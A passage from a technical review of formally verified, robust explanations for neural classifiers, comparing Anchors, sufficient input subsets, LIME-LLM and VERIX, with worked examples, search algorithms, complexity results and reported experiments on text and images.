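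Small bounds avoid this but weaken the guarantee. In their main comparison, Wu and colleagues set ε to 5% for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs. If brightness has 256 levels, 0.5% is little more than one level. For a traffic sign, the kept pixels are therefore guaranteed to fix the prediction only if every other pixel changes by about one level or less. A person who sees an arrow highlighted on a sign will probably take the highlight to mean much more, for instance that the network would recognise the same arrow against a different background.

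The same paper uses an example to criticize explanations with no guarantee, but the example also shows what a small bound can miss. An explanation of a diagnosis might name only the patient's skin lesions, even though the model gives different diagnoses to patients with similar lesions and different skin tones. Suppose skin tone is a feature with the values 0, 0.5 and 1, and ε is 0.1. No allowed replacement changes the skin tone, so a robust explanation can leave the feature out and hide the bias. With no bound on that feature, the explanation would have to include it whenever a different tone could change the diagnosis.

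The definition already permits a compromise, because each feature has its own replacement set. Skin tone can range over all its values while a measured quantity varies only within its measurement error. The choice of sets then depends on what each feature means, and a single number for the whole input cannot express it. Pixels and embedding coordinates mean little individually, so choosing one bound over another is much harder to justify.

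### Ruling out impossible inputs

Giving each feature its own set of allowed values still lets features vary independently, which can produce impossible combinations of individually reasonable values. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) gives the examples of a pregnant man and rain that leaves the road dry. The first remedy is to test an explanation only on inputs that satisfy constraints ruling out such combinations. A set of features is then sufficient if every *possible* input with the same values for those features gets the same prediction.

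Allowing only replacements that satisfy known constraints never makes the shortest explanations longer, and it can make them shorter. Suppose a classifier gives a warning only if it is raining or the road is wet. Without constraints, an explanation for no warning must include both "it is not raining" and "the road is dry". If rain always wets the road, "the road is dry" is enough, because it rules out rain.

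The explanation for the film review in the previous section, "A truly funny but uneven film", can shrink in the same way. "Funny" alone was not a robust explanation, because replacing the other five words could lower the total from 1.7 to −0.55. If a constraint allows at most one of "truly" and "uneven" to change, the largest possible fall is 0.10 + 0.80 + 0.35 + 0.40 = 1.65. The total then stays at 0.05 or above, so "funny" alone is a robust explanation under that constraint.

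But constraints can also allow bad explanations. Suppose a classifier uses only whether it is raining. On a dry day with a dry road, "the road is dry" is a valid explanation of its output, since a dry road implies no rain. Without constraints, a subset-minimal explanation never contains a feature that the model ignores. Cooper and Amgoud call explanations like "the road is dry" superfluous, and show that there can be a great many of them. In one of their examples, a classifier uses a single feature, which is 1 exactly when at least half of the others are 1. With 21 features, all equal to 1, that single feature is a sufficient explanation, and so is each of the 184,756 sets of ten features chosen from the other twenty.

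To fix this, they discard an explanation if another valid one covers all the same possible inputs and more. For example, they discard "the road is dry" because "it is not raining" covers the days with a dry road and also some with a wet one. In the example with 21 features, the only explanation left is the single feature that the classifier uses. However, Cooper and Amgoud prove that finding an explanation becomes computationally much harder under constraints. Checking only a sample of possible inputs reduces the computation, but the explanations of different predictions may then no longer be coherent with one another.

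The resulting guarantee holds for every input that satisfies the constraints, so its value depends on how good the constraints are. It doesn't cover a record that lists a man as pregnant because of a data-entry error, for example. An expert could plausibly write down the important constraints for a table with a few dozen columns, but nobody has such a list for English. The rule that "a" or "an" must agree with the next word is easy to state, but it is hard to specify when a sentence makes sense. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska think that fixed algorithms can't even negate sentences reliably.

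### Replacements written by a language model

A language model can produce fluent text without a list of rules. LIME deletes words at random, which turns "The movie was bad" into fragments like "movie bad". *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses which words to keep and has a language model replace the rest. It generates 20 texts for each input. Half use neutral replacements meant to preserve the predicted class. For the other half, the language model is told to push the prediction towards another class and may not replace important words with synonyms. As in LIME, a linear model fitted to the classifier's outputs then gives each word a weight.

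Mihaila and colleagues tested this on 150 short texts that a BERT classifier had labelled correctly, comparing the weights with the words human annotators had marked as important. Their main measure is the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random weights would score about 0.5. On film reviews the method scored 0.68 and LIME 0.51. On sentences with grammatical errors the scores were 0.60 and 0.26. These results show that fluent replacements bring the weights closer to human judgement, but they don't show whether the weights describe the model's behaviour more accurately. If the classifier got the right answer by relying on an irrelevant word, an accurate explanation would give that word a high weight and score badly.

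The method makes no claim to robustness, but its texts could be used to test a robust explanation, with strengths opposite to those of the box. A fluent text that keeps the chosen words and changes the prediction is a counterexample that a person could actually have written, not an artefact of the embedding. Finding none proves very little. If 5% of the fluent replacements changed the prediction, 20 independent random samples would miss all of them 36% of the time, and at 1% they would miss them 82% of the time. Texts written to change the prediction should reveal failures more often than random ones, while the neutral half should reveal fewer, because the language model was instructed to preserve the class. The outcome also depends on which language model writes the texts, so a further attempt with another model might produce a counterexample where the first produced none.

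## How often do short explanations fail when the other words are replaced?

Two well-known methods for finding short explanations, sufficient input subsets and Anchors, would both return "funny" alone as the reason for the positive prediction on "A truly funny but uneven film". This explanation is not robust, because the worst replacements of the other five words make the classifier's total score negative. Sufficient input subsets tests an explanation by masking the omitted words, while Anchors replaces them with random samples. Neither method searches for the worst combination of replacements. When researchers ran harder tests on such explanations, most failed.

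### Explanations that hold under masking

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features that keeps the model's confidence in a decision at or above a threshold τ when all the other features are masked. They usually mask a feature by replacing it with its average value in the data.

The search starts with the whole text and masks the word whose loss reduces confidence least. It then runs the model on the remaining words to choose the next one to mask, and continues until none are left. Finally, it restores the words in reverse order and stops as soon as confidence reaches τ. The search masks every word because confidence can fall below τ and recover as more words are masked, so stopping the first time it falls below τ could leave unnecessary words in the result.

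In the film review, suppose that a masked word adds nothing to the total and that any total above 0 is enough. The search masks "uneven" first because that raises the total to 2.7. It then masks "a", "but", "film", "truly" and finally "funny". Restoring "funny" brings the total to 2.0, so {funny} is a sufficient input subset. The method then sets "funny" aside and searches the other five words for another subset, but it stops immediately because their total is −0.3.

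On longer texts, this repetition can produce several separate reasons. For a beer review that a network rated highly for aroma, Carter and colleagues found three subsets with no words in common. They also found that subsets taken from one network were typically not enough for another network of similar accuracy to make the same decision, which suggests that the two relied on different evidence.

Carter and colleagues prove that masking any further feature of a subset would take the confidence below τ. This shows that the subset is minimal only when the mask is the sole replacement for each word. They also tried replacing features with values drawn at random from the data instead of averages, and the predictions changed by roughly the same amount. That supports using the average to represent typical replacements, but it doesn't show how much the worst replacements would change the predictions.

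### Questions reduced to one word

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed that a model may need very little of a text to make the same prediction when the rest is deleted rather than replaced. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly removes the least important word as long as the prediction stays the same. It estimates a word's importance from the gradient, which measures how quickly the model's confidence changes as the word's embedding changes. They applied it to questions about a paragraph, questions about an image, and pairs of sentences in which the model had to decide whether the second followed from the first. They shortened only the question or the second sentence.

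In one example, the model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Tesla. It gave the same answer when the question was cut to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The shortest versions that kept the prediction averaged 2.3 words for both paragraph and image questions, and 1.5 for the sentence pairs. People's accuracy on image questions fell from 76% to 41% when they saw only the shortened questions. When choosing between a reduced input and one with words removed at random, they showed little preference.

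By the deletion test, the word "did" explains the model's answer. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about fragments. In another example, the paragraph describes where two football teams trained, and the question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. Input reduction removes "Broncos" first. The question then has no definite answer, but the model still gives the correct answer to the original question with a confidence of about 0.9.

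Replacing "Broncos" with the other team's name, "Panthers", would be more informative than deleting it, because deletion can't show whether the model's answer depends on which team the question is about. If the answer stayed the same after the replacement, it wouldn't depend on the team. If it changed, as it should, no explanation that omits "Broncos" would be robust to that replacement.

Feng and colleagues then trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs. On the paragraph questions, the average length of a reduced input rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and it rose less on the other tasks. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. The length of an explanation found by deleting words therefore depends partly on how a model handles fragments that it may never be given in use.

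### How Anchors samples replacements

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces the words outside the explanation with other words. Its original text sampler picks random words with the same part of speech and favours those with similar embeddings, so the sampled sentences are mostly coherent. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", which the classifier labelled positive, the anchor is {not, bad}, and the classifier also labels at least 95% of the sampled sentences containing both words as positive.

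Two quantities describe an anchor *A* for a text *x* and a classifier *M*. If *z* is a text drawn from the sampling distribution, then

precision(*A*) = P(*M*(*z*) = *M*(*x*) | *z* contains the words in *A*)

coverage(*A*) = P(*z* contains the words in *A*).

Precision is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the anchor's words are present. Coverage is the share of sampled texts to which the anchor applies. The method looks for the anchor with the highest coverage among those whose precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95.

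Computing the precision exactly is infeasible, so the method estimates it. It starts with an empty anchor, adds one word at a time, and draws samples until it can identify the most precise candidates. It keeps the ten best at each step and accepts one when a lower confidence bound on its precision exceeds τ. The guarantee is therefore that, with a probability of about 95%, the anchor keeps the prediction the same in at least 95% of samples.

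That can be enough for the purpose Ribeiro and colleagues had in mind. They asked 26 students to predict what a classifier would do on new cases, or to say that they didn't know. On income data, the students' predictions were right 55% of the time with no explanation, 68% after one LIME explanation and 100% after one anchor. They made predictions on only 43% of cases after the anchor, compared with 89% after LIME, so they seem to have learned from the anchor when not to guess. On data about reoffending, their predictions were right about 98% of the time with either method. No adversary had chosen any of these cases to break the explanation.

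### A precision of 0.998

The film review shows how an anchor can be very precise without being robust. Suppose a sampler keeps "funny" and replaces each of the other five words independently. For each word, it picks the worst replacement with probability 0.1 and otherwise picks one that leaves the score unchanged.

The worst replacements for "truly" and "uneven" together lower the total by 1.40, from 1.7 to 0.30. The worst replacement for either "but" or "film" then takes it below zero, while the one for "a" is too small to do so. If "truly" or "uneven" keeps its score, the remaining falls add up to at most 1.65 and the prediction stays positive. The prediction therefore changes only if "truly", "uneven" and at least one of "but" and "film" get their worst replacements, which has a probability of

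0.1 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.0019.

The explanation {funny} is not robust, even though its precision of 0.998 is well above the usual threshold. It is the only one-word anchor. If "funny" can vary in the same way as the other words, its worst replacement changes the prediction, so the precision is at most 0.90.

Sampling will usually miss the problem. A simple statistical test could accept a precision above 0.95 after 59 samples in a row leave the prediction unchanged, and {funny} has an 89% chance of passing that test. Anchors uses a more elaborate rule, but it can also stop sampling long before it finds a failure this rare.

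Raising the precision threshold to 0.999 would exclude {funny} but still admit {funny, film}, which has a precision of exactly 0.999 and isn't robust either. Only a precision of exactly 1 guarantees that no replacement the sampler can produce changes the prediction.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes a similar distinction in theory. It treats an explanation as informative if it narrows down the functions that the model could be computing. An anchor with a precision of 1 is informative whatever kind of function the model computes. If the model is a decision tree, an anchor with a precision below 1 is informative only if the tree's size is limited, because a large enough tree can include exceptions almost anywhere.

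The threshold can even allow an empty anchor, which has no features. In *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026), which studies linear classifiers that may decline to answer, anchors had an average of 0.16 features on images of handwritten digits. Since an anchor that isn't empty has at least one feature, at least 84% must have been empty. An empty anchor requires only that 95% of all samples get the same prediction, so many inputs may get a different prediction, whereas an empty robust explanation requires every input to get the same one.

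### Testing anchors for text with a verifier

La Malfa and colleagues measured how often high-precision anchors are robust. They chose 40 texts from each of two sentiment datasets, film reviews (SST) and tweets, and computed anchors for fully connected and convolutional networks, using a language model to sample replacement words. They then used verifiers to test whether each anchor kept the prediction the same for every point in a box around the *k* nearest neighbours of each omitted word, with *k* = 15 for the fully connected networks and *k* = 25 for the convolutional ones.

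| Network | Dataset | *k* | Mean precision of anchors | Share robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | SST | 15 | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected | Twitter | 15 | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional | SST | 25 | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional | Twitter | 25 | 0.971 | 5.4% |

With 40 texts, 12.5% is five anchors and 7.5% is three. La Malfa and colleagues also deliberately included very positive and very negative texts, as well as difficult cases such as double negations, so the sample was not random. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to sentiment texts in general. The large gap between precision and robustness is harder to dismiss, because all four groups of anchors have a mean precision above 0.97 and a failure rate of at least 87%.

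La Malfa and colleagues describe the anchors for convolutional networks as even more brittle, but those anchors were also tested on larger boxes. A larger *k* can only make robustness harder to achieve, so the results don't separate the effect of the network from the effect of box size.

A more serious problem is that the boxes and the sampler cover different inputs. La Malfa and colleagues expected precise anchors to be fairly robust because the boxes are small compared with the range of texts the language model can produce. But a box also contains points that don't correspond to any word. The sampler can never produce these points, yet one of them is enough for a verifier to reject an anchor. The test shows that most of these anchors don't imply the prediction throughout the box, but not how many would fail on a text that someone could write.

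La Malfa and colleagues also acknowledge that anchors are not meant to provide this kind of guarantee. An anchor that fails the verifier may still have its stated precision.

### Replacing the background of an image

For images, Anchors divides the picture into segments, keeps some and lays another image over the rest. Wu and colleagues tested 100 anchors for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 100 for traffic signs (GTSRB) by laying other images from the same dataset over the omitted parts. They counted an anchor as robust if none of these overlays changed the prediction.

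| Overlays per anchor | MNIST anchors that held | GTSRB anchors that held |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | 72 |
| 100 | 52 | 23 |
| 500 | 40 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 15 |

In one case, the anchor covered part of a "keep right" sign, and with a different background the network classified the image as "yield" with 99.92% confidence. On MNIST, most anchors failed even though they kept an average of 495 of the 784 pixels.

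The decline from 85 to 37 would be expected if many anchors have a precision that is high but below 1. An anchor with a precision of 0.95 has a 60% chance of surviving ten independent overlays and less than a 1% chance of surviving a hundred. The anchors that survived a thousand must mostly have had a precision above 0.997. The results are compatible with what Anchors claims, and the count of "robust" anchors would probably have kept falling with more overlays.

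The comparison with VERIX is less fair than it looks because the two kinds of explanation were tested differently. Wu and colleagues list the VERIX explanations as 100% robust, but only against brightness changes of up to 5% for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs, whereas the anchors were overlaid on entirely different images. A VERIX explanation could easily fail the overlay test, and an anchor that failed it might still hold for every brightness change of up to 5%.

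*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a like-for-like test, judging every method by whether the kept pixels fix the prediction when the others can change only within a set distance of their original values. Across 100 images per dataset, 25% of anchors passed for MNIST, 17% for GTSRB and 3% for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Sufficient input subsets did worse, with 22%, 6% and 0%. If some of these explanations failed only because the verifier's bounds were loose, the true shares would be higher. Even so, both methods mostly failed in this test, although it did not change the background as drastically as the VERIX test did.

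The weakness also appears outside worst-case tests. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025) define sufficiency much as Anchors does, as a high probability that the prediction stays the same when the other features are sampled. They trained networks to predict the next step in four logs of bank and IT processes and to output an explanation with each prediction. These explanations were sufficient substantially more often than anchors computed after training. Because they trained the networks to give sufficient explanations, the difference reflects that training as much as it reflects Anchors.

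### Adding the missing words

La Malfa and colleagues assign each word a weight and repair a non-robust explanation by searching for the robust explanation with the lowest total weight that contains all of its words. If all words have the same weight, the repair adds as few words as possible. A solution always exists because an explanation that includes every word is robust. Earlier work on repair had covered only boosted trees, classifiers that add up the outputs of many decision trees.

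In the film review, adding either "truly" or "uneven" to the anchor {funny} repairs it. The added word shows which part of the review the anchor had depended on without including it. The anchor was precise only because the sampler rarely gave "truly" and "uneven" their worst replacements at the same time.

La Malfa and colleagues demonstrate the repair on three film reviews that a convolutional network with an accuracy of 0.89 classified correctly. They use boxes with *k* = 25. Two of the reviews begin "The film just might turn on many people to opera" and "There are far worse messages to teach a young audience", and the third is "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected". None of the three anchors was robust, and the algorithm found the smallest set of extra words that made each one robust.

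The third review is a good test because its positive meaning depends on reading "not" and "dreadful" together. A fully connected network in the same paper labelled it negative, and La Malfa and colleagues conclude that this network failed to recognise the double negation. A repaired explanation therefore applies only to the network it was computed for, and the same words might support the opposite prediction in another network.

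A repair adds as few words as possible to the original explanation, but the result is not always subset-minimal, because the search cannot drop any of the original words. Suppose the original explanation is {film}, which passes the deletion test with a score of 0.2. The shortest repair adds "funny" and one of "truly", "uneven" or "but". If it adds "truly", the explanation has three words, although "funny" and "truly" would be enough. Checking afterwards for unnecessary words would remove "film", but the result would no longer contain the original explanation.

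Repair also makes an explanation apply to fewer texts. La Malfa and colleagues prove that adding words can never increase coverage. In the film example, repairing {funny} to {funny, truly} raises the precision from 0.998 to 1. If the sampler keeps each word half of the time, the repair also halves the share of sampled texts that the explanation covers, from 0.5 to 0.25.

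## How is the smallest robust explanation of a text found?

A review of 50 words has about 10¹⁵ subsets, too many to check one by one. La Malfa and colleagues instead use two algorithms, each of which can find a smallest robust explanation. The first collects sets of words whose replacement changes the prediction, and looks for the fewest words that include at least one from each set. The second looks for the largest set of words that can all change without affecting the prediction. Both can also give words different weights and minimise the total weight, but the examples here weight every word equally.

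### Explanations and flipping sets

A flipping set is a set of words whose replacement can change the prediction while the rest of the text stays fixed. The contrastive explanations described earlier are the minimal flipping sets. A robust explanation must share at least one word with each of them, and any subset of the text's words that does so is robust. This is because a subset that is not robust has a counterexample that changes only words outside it, and those words include a minimal flipping set that shares no word with the subset.

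The review "A truly funny but uneven film" has three minimal flipping sets: {funny}, {truly, uneven, film} and {truly, uneven, but}. Each can lower the score by at least the 1.7 needed to change the prediction.

A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. The minimal hitting sets here are {funny, truly}, {funny, uneven} and {funny, film, but}, which are the review's three subset-minimal explanations.

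The relation also holds in reverse. The minimal sets that hit all three explanations are the three minimal flipping sets, {"funny"}, {"truly", "uneven", "but"} and {"truly", "uneven", "film"}.

*Distance-Restricted Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) traces this duality to Raymond Reiter's 1987 result on diagnosing faulty systems. In Reiter's setting, a conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, and a diagnosis is a minimal hitting set of the conflicts. The duality doesn't depend on how far a word can move, so it holds for ε-balls, boxes and synonym lists.

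### Searching with counterexamples

If we had a list of all minimal flipping sets, we could find the smallest explanation without running the network again. But the list can be very long. The ten-word review described earlier, whose prediction survives any five worst replacements but not six, has 210 minimal flipping sets. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore adapted a method from logical abduction that adds flipping sets to the list only as it needs them:

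1. Find a smallest set of words that hits every flipping set on the list.
2. Use a verifier to check whether this candidate is robust.
3. If it is, return it. Otherwise, add the words changed by the counterexample to the list and go back to step 1.

On the film review, the search could go like this:

| Round | Candidate | Result of the check | Words changed by the counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
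| 1 | no words | not robust | funny |
| 2 | funny | not robust | truly, uneven, film |
| 3 | funny, film | not robust | truly, uneven, but |
| 4 | funny, truly | robust | none |

In round 3, {funny, truly} and {funny, uneven} also hit both sets on the list, and choosing either would have ended the search a round earlier.

The first candidate to pass the check is a smallest robust explanation, because every robust explanation must contain at least one word from each flipping set on the list, and the candidate is a smallest set that does. The search must end because each counterexample changes only words outside the candidate. The new flipping set therefore contains none of the candidate's words, so that candidate can't come up again.

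Even an incomplete list of flipping sets gives a lower bound on the length of the explanation. To get such a bound, *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) searches for flipping sets of one or two features and computes the fewest features needed to include at least one from each set. In the film review, {funny} is the only minimal flipping set with one or two words, so the bound is one word. Including sets of three raises the bound to two words, which is the true length.

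### Why sparse attacks help

The search above took only four rounds because the counterexamples changed few words. A verifier may instead return a counterexample that replaces every omitted word. If it always did so for the film review, the search would need 8 to 21 checks, depending on the order in which it tried candidates of equal size. The search would have to reject the empty set and all six single words before trying any pair, and only two of the fifteen pairs are robust.

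A counterexample that changes *s* words rules out every subset that contains none of them, or 1/2ˢ of all subsets. The counterexample that changes only "funny" rules out half of the subsets, and one that changes three words rules out an eighth. A counterexample that changes 40 words of a 50-word review rules out fewer than one subset in a trillion.

La Malfa and colleagues found that the original method often failed to finish in reasonable time when the replacement sets were large, so they added a search for sparse attacks, which are counterexamples that change few words. Their procedure picks a few of the omitted words at random and moves their embeddings, within the allowed bounds, in a direction computed from the network's gradient. It keeps the result if the prediction changes. After a successful round, it tries again with one word fewer, until it runs out of words or reaches a limit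 on attempts.

These attacks speed up the search because they produce many counterexamples without calling the verifier for each one, and because the small flipping sets rule out more candidates. The guarantee still holds, since running the network confirms that each counterexample changes the prediction, and the search ends only when the verifier proves that a candidate is robust. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) later proposed algorithms for finding the smallest flipping sets within a distance bound.

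Sparse attacks help much less if the text has no small flipping sets. In the ten-word review above, changing the prediction takes six replacements, any six words will do, and the smallest explanations have five words. For each set of four words, the only flipping set it doesn't overlap is the other six words. The search therefore has to find all 210 six-word flipping sets to rule out every four-word explanation. For a twenty-word text in which changing the prediction takes eleven replacements, and any eleven words will do, it would have to find 167,960 flipping sets.

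### Finding the words that can be left free

The other algorithm instead looks for the largest set of words that can be left free, meaning that no combination of allowed replacements for them changes the prediction. The remaining words form a smallest robust explanation. If words have different weights, the algorithm looks for the free set with the highest total weight, which leaves the explanation with the lowest total weight. La Malfa and colleagues adapted this search from a 2012 algorithm by Isil Dillig and colleagues for logical formulas.

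A branch-and-bound search finds the smallest robust explanation. The algorithm picks a word and considers two branches, one with the word free and one with it fixed, then does the same for the next word. Without shortcuts, it might have to examine every subset of words, so it uses checks to cut off branches that can't contain a better answer.

If freeing a word allows a counterexample, the algorithm skips that branch, because freeing more words can't remove the counterexample. After freeing a word, it tests each undecided word together with the words already free and keeps fixed any that would allow the prediction to change, since they can't be free anywhere in that branch. It also abandons a branch if freeing all its undecided words wouldn't beat the best free set found so far.

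Suppose the algorithm starts with "funny" in the film review. Replacing this word alone can change the prediction, so it has to stay fixed. The algorithm then frees "a", "truly" and "but", whose falls add up to 1.05. Freeing "uneven" as well would bring the total to 1.85, above the limit of 1.7, so "uneven" also stays fixed. Freeing "film" instead brings the total to 1.45, so the algorithm frees it. The explanation is the two fixed words, {funny, uneven}.

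A shorter explanation would have to leave five words free, which means every word except "funny". Every remaining branch keeps at least one of those five fixed, so the algorithm can stop. If it had started with "a", the branch that keeps "a" fixed would still have had five undecided words, including "funny", and would have needed more checks. La Malfa and colleagues therefore recommend trying early the words that can't be freed. If words have different costs, the researchers start with the highest-cost words.

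Branch and bound has an advantage over the hitting-set search if the user has to stop early. Whenever a check shows that a set of words can be left free, the other words are a robust explanation, although perhaps a long one. The hitting-set search gives only a lower bound on the explanation's length until its last check succeeds.

Once either algorithm has found a smallest explanation, the user can find any others by checking every subset of the same size. This takes at most fifteen checks for two words out of six, but up to about 2.1 million for five words out of fifty.

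### How hard is the problem?

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) show in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that, for neural networks with yes-or-no features, even a single robustness check is hard in the worst case. This is because a network's units can reproduce logical operations. If an input *x* is 0 or 1, a unit computing max(0, 1 − *x*) gives "not *x*". A unit computing max(0, *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) outputs 1 only if all *n* inputs are 1, which is a logical "and". A network can therefore represent any logical formula, and checking whether its empty explanation, which fixes no features, is robust means checking whether the formula has the same value for every input.

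Their results put each problem in a class according to how the computation grows with the size of the model and input:

| Model | Check one explanation | Find a smallest explanation | Find a smallest flipping set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |

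No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, but one can quickly confirm a proposed solution. For example, running the network once confirms that certain replacements change its prediction. For a coNP-complete problem, one can instead quickly confirm the answer "no". A single counterexample shows that an explanation is not robust, but no known method always gives a short proof that an explanation is robust.

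Finding a smallest explanation adds a search over subsets to the search over replacements, which puts it in the harder class Σ₂ᵖ. Under standard assumptions, the search could take more than a polynomial number of steps even if each check were instant. Finding a smallest explanation is hard even for decision trees, where checking one is easy. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) proves that for any collection of sets, one can build a decision tree and an input whose subset-minimal explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of that collection.

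These results describe the worst case, which Barceló and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. An individual text can be much easier, especially if it has a few small flipping sets. But using fewer layers does not remove the problem, because the hardness results already hold for networks with only a few layers.

The search over subsets is unnecessary if a subset-minimal explanation is enough. Huang and Marques-Silva start with all features fixed and free them one at a time, fixing a feature again if the verifier finds a counterexample. This takes one check per feature, or six for the film review, whatever the order. Freeing the review's words in their original order gives {funny, uneven}, which is a smallest explanation. Starting with "uneven" and "truly" instead gives {funny, but, film}, which is one word longer.

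This method also works better when the verifier runs out of time. If a check doesn't finish, the method can keep the feature fixed, and the explanation will still be robust but may include unnecessary features. The hitting-set search can do something similar by treating the unfinished check as a counterexample that changes every omitted word. Its final explanation would also be robust, but it would no longer be guaranteed to be the smallest.

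Huang and Marques-Silva tested their method on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 units but only five input features. Each explanation therefore needed only five checks, but the checks took longer when ε increased from 0.05 to 0.1 because the verifier had to search a larger region.

In *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024) search for a smallest explanation only in a part of the system where this is easier. In one example, a neural network reads two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, and a logical rule determines that the first is not greater than the second. The smallest explanation of the rule's result needs only the first digit of each number, because a three-digit number that starts with 0 is smaller than one that starts with 1. The method then computes subset-minimal explanations of how the network read those two digits.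 The combined explanation is subset-minimal, but another explanation might use fewer pixels.

### The 2021 experiments

La Malfa and colleagues tested both algorithms on film reviews from SST and IMDB and on tweets. They chose 40 texts from each dataset, half positive and half negative. The SST and Twitter texts had 10 to 50 words, and the IMDB texts had 25 to 100. The classifiers were fully connected and convolutional networks with three to six layers and at most about 20,000 parameters, the numbers a network learns during training. Their accuracy ranged from 69% to 89%.

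Each word's embedding had only five numbers. La Malfa and colleagues considered this the best trade-off between accuracy and the guarantees they wanted to provide. They argued that compact embeddings are good enough for sentiment analysis, and expected richer ones to matter more for harder tasks.

The search used two verifiers, Marabou and Neurify. Marabou was fast on fully connected networks but needed a lot of memory for convolutional ones. Neurify handled convolutional networks more efficiently but required inputs to be square grids, which is awkward for text.

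For replacements within an ε-ball, they report these times in seconds:

| ε | Branch and bound | Hitting sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 ± 8 | 64 ± 64 |
| 0.05 | 176 ± 176 | 340 ± 335 |
| 0.1 | 2,540 ± 2,539 | 3,563 ± 3,536 |

Branch and bound was about eight times as fast as the hitting-set search at ε = 0.01 but only 1.4 times as fast at ε = 0.1.

The spread is nearly as large as the central figure in every case. La Malfa and colleagues don't define the spread, but it looks like half the range around a midpoint rather than a standard deviation around a mean, because the explanation lengths they report in the same form all have an upper end of exactly ten words. If the times are reported the same way, branch and bound took between 0.6 and 5,079 seconds at ε = 0.1, and the hitting-set search took between 28 and 7,099. The central figures would then be a poor guide to how long a typical text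 takes.

Five individual texts show how unpredictable the times are. La Malfa and colleagues stopped a search after two hours, or 7,200 seconds:

| Text | ε | Hitting sets alone | Hitting sets with sparse attacks | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "insanely hilarious!" | 0.05 | 88 s | 9 s | 48 s |
| "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" | 0.05 | 115 s | 10 s | 0.4 s |
| "this one is baaaaad movie!" | 0.05 | timeout | 79 s | 0.8 s |
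| A tweet about a day of chores | 0.1 | timeout | 1,521 s | 0.4 s |
| A tweet asking for a reply | 0.05 | timeout | 159 s | 931 s |

Sparse attacks made the search about ten times as fast on the first two texts and let it finish on the other three. La Malfa and colleagues chose these examples to show the benefit of the attacks, so the average improvement may be smaller. Branch and bound was faster on three of the texts, by a factor of more than 3,000 in one case, but slower on the other two. It would therefore make sense to run both algorithms at once and stop when one finishes.

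With boxes around each word's nearest neighbours, the largest network they could handle was a fully connected one for IMDB reviews that took 100 words as input. Each box enclosed 25 neighbours. Longer inputs had improved accuracy on this dataset, from 70% with 25 words to 77% with 50 and 81% with 100, but each extra word doubles the number of subsets.

These networks are tiny by today's standards. The smaller version of BERT, a 2018 language model that many text classifiers build on, has about 110 million parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as the largest network in these tests. It represents each word or word fragment with 768 numbers instead of five, so a text of 50 words or fragments gives a verifier 38,400 input values instead of 250. Large language models now often have hundreds of billions of parameters, at least ten million times as many as the networks that took La Malfa and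 colleagues up to two hours per text.

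## How are robust explanations of images found?

An image has far more features than the reviews and tweets that La Malfa and colleagues explained. A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 784 features, one for each pixel in its 28 × 28 grid. These form about 10²³⁶ subsets, compared with about 10¹⁵ for a 50-word review. A traffic sign from the GTSRB dataset has 1,024 pixels.

The best way to speed up the search for a smallest explanation also works poorly on images. In text, a counterexample that changes only a few words rules out many candidate explanations. If each pixel's brightness can change by only a few percent, altering the prediction may require slight changes to many pixels. A counterexample that changes 100 pixels rules out only one subset in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Wu and colleagues considered smallest explanations impractical to compute for images, so they designed VERIX to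 find subset-minimal ones instead. They also point out that pixels vary continuously, whereas they describe word replacements as discrete. This difference matters less than the number of features, because the verifiers that La Malfa and colleagues used also had to cover every point in a continuous box around each word.

### The deletion loop

VERIX uses the same loop as Huang and Marques-Silva, starting with every pixel fixed and trying to free them one at a time. For each pixel, it uses a verifier to check whether the prediction stays the same when this pixel and all the pixels already freed change together, each by up to ε. If the verifier proves that it does, VERIX frees the pixel. Otherwise, the pixel stays fixed and becomes part of the explanation. An image of a digit requires 784 checks, one per pixel.

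In an illustration with nine pixels, VERIX frees pixels 1, 2 and 3, keeps 4 and 5, frees 6 and 7, keeps 8 and frees 9. The kept pixels, 4, 5 and 8, are the explanation.

The last successful check, for pixel 9, is enough to show that this explanation is robust. It covers simultaneous changes to pixels 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 9, which are exactly the omitted pixels. If the verifier is sound, no allowed change to those pixels alters the prediction.

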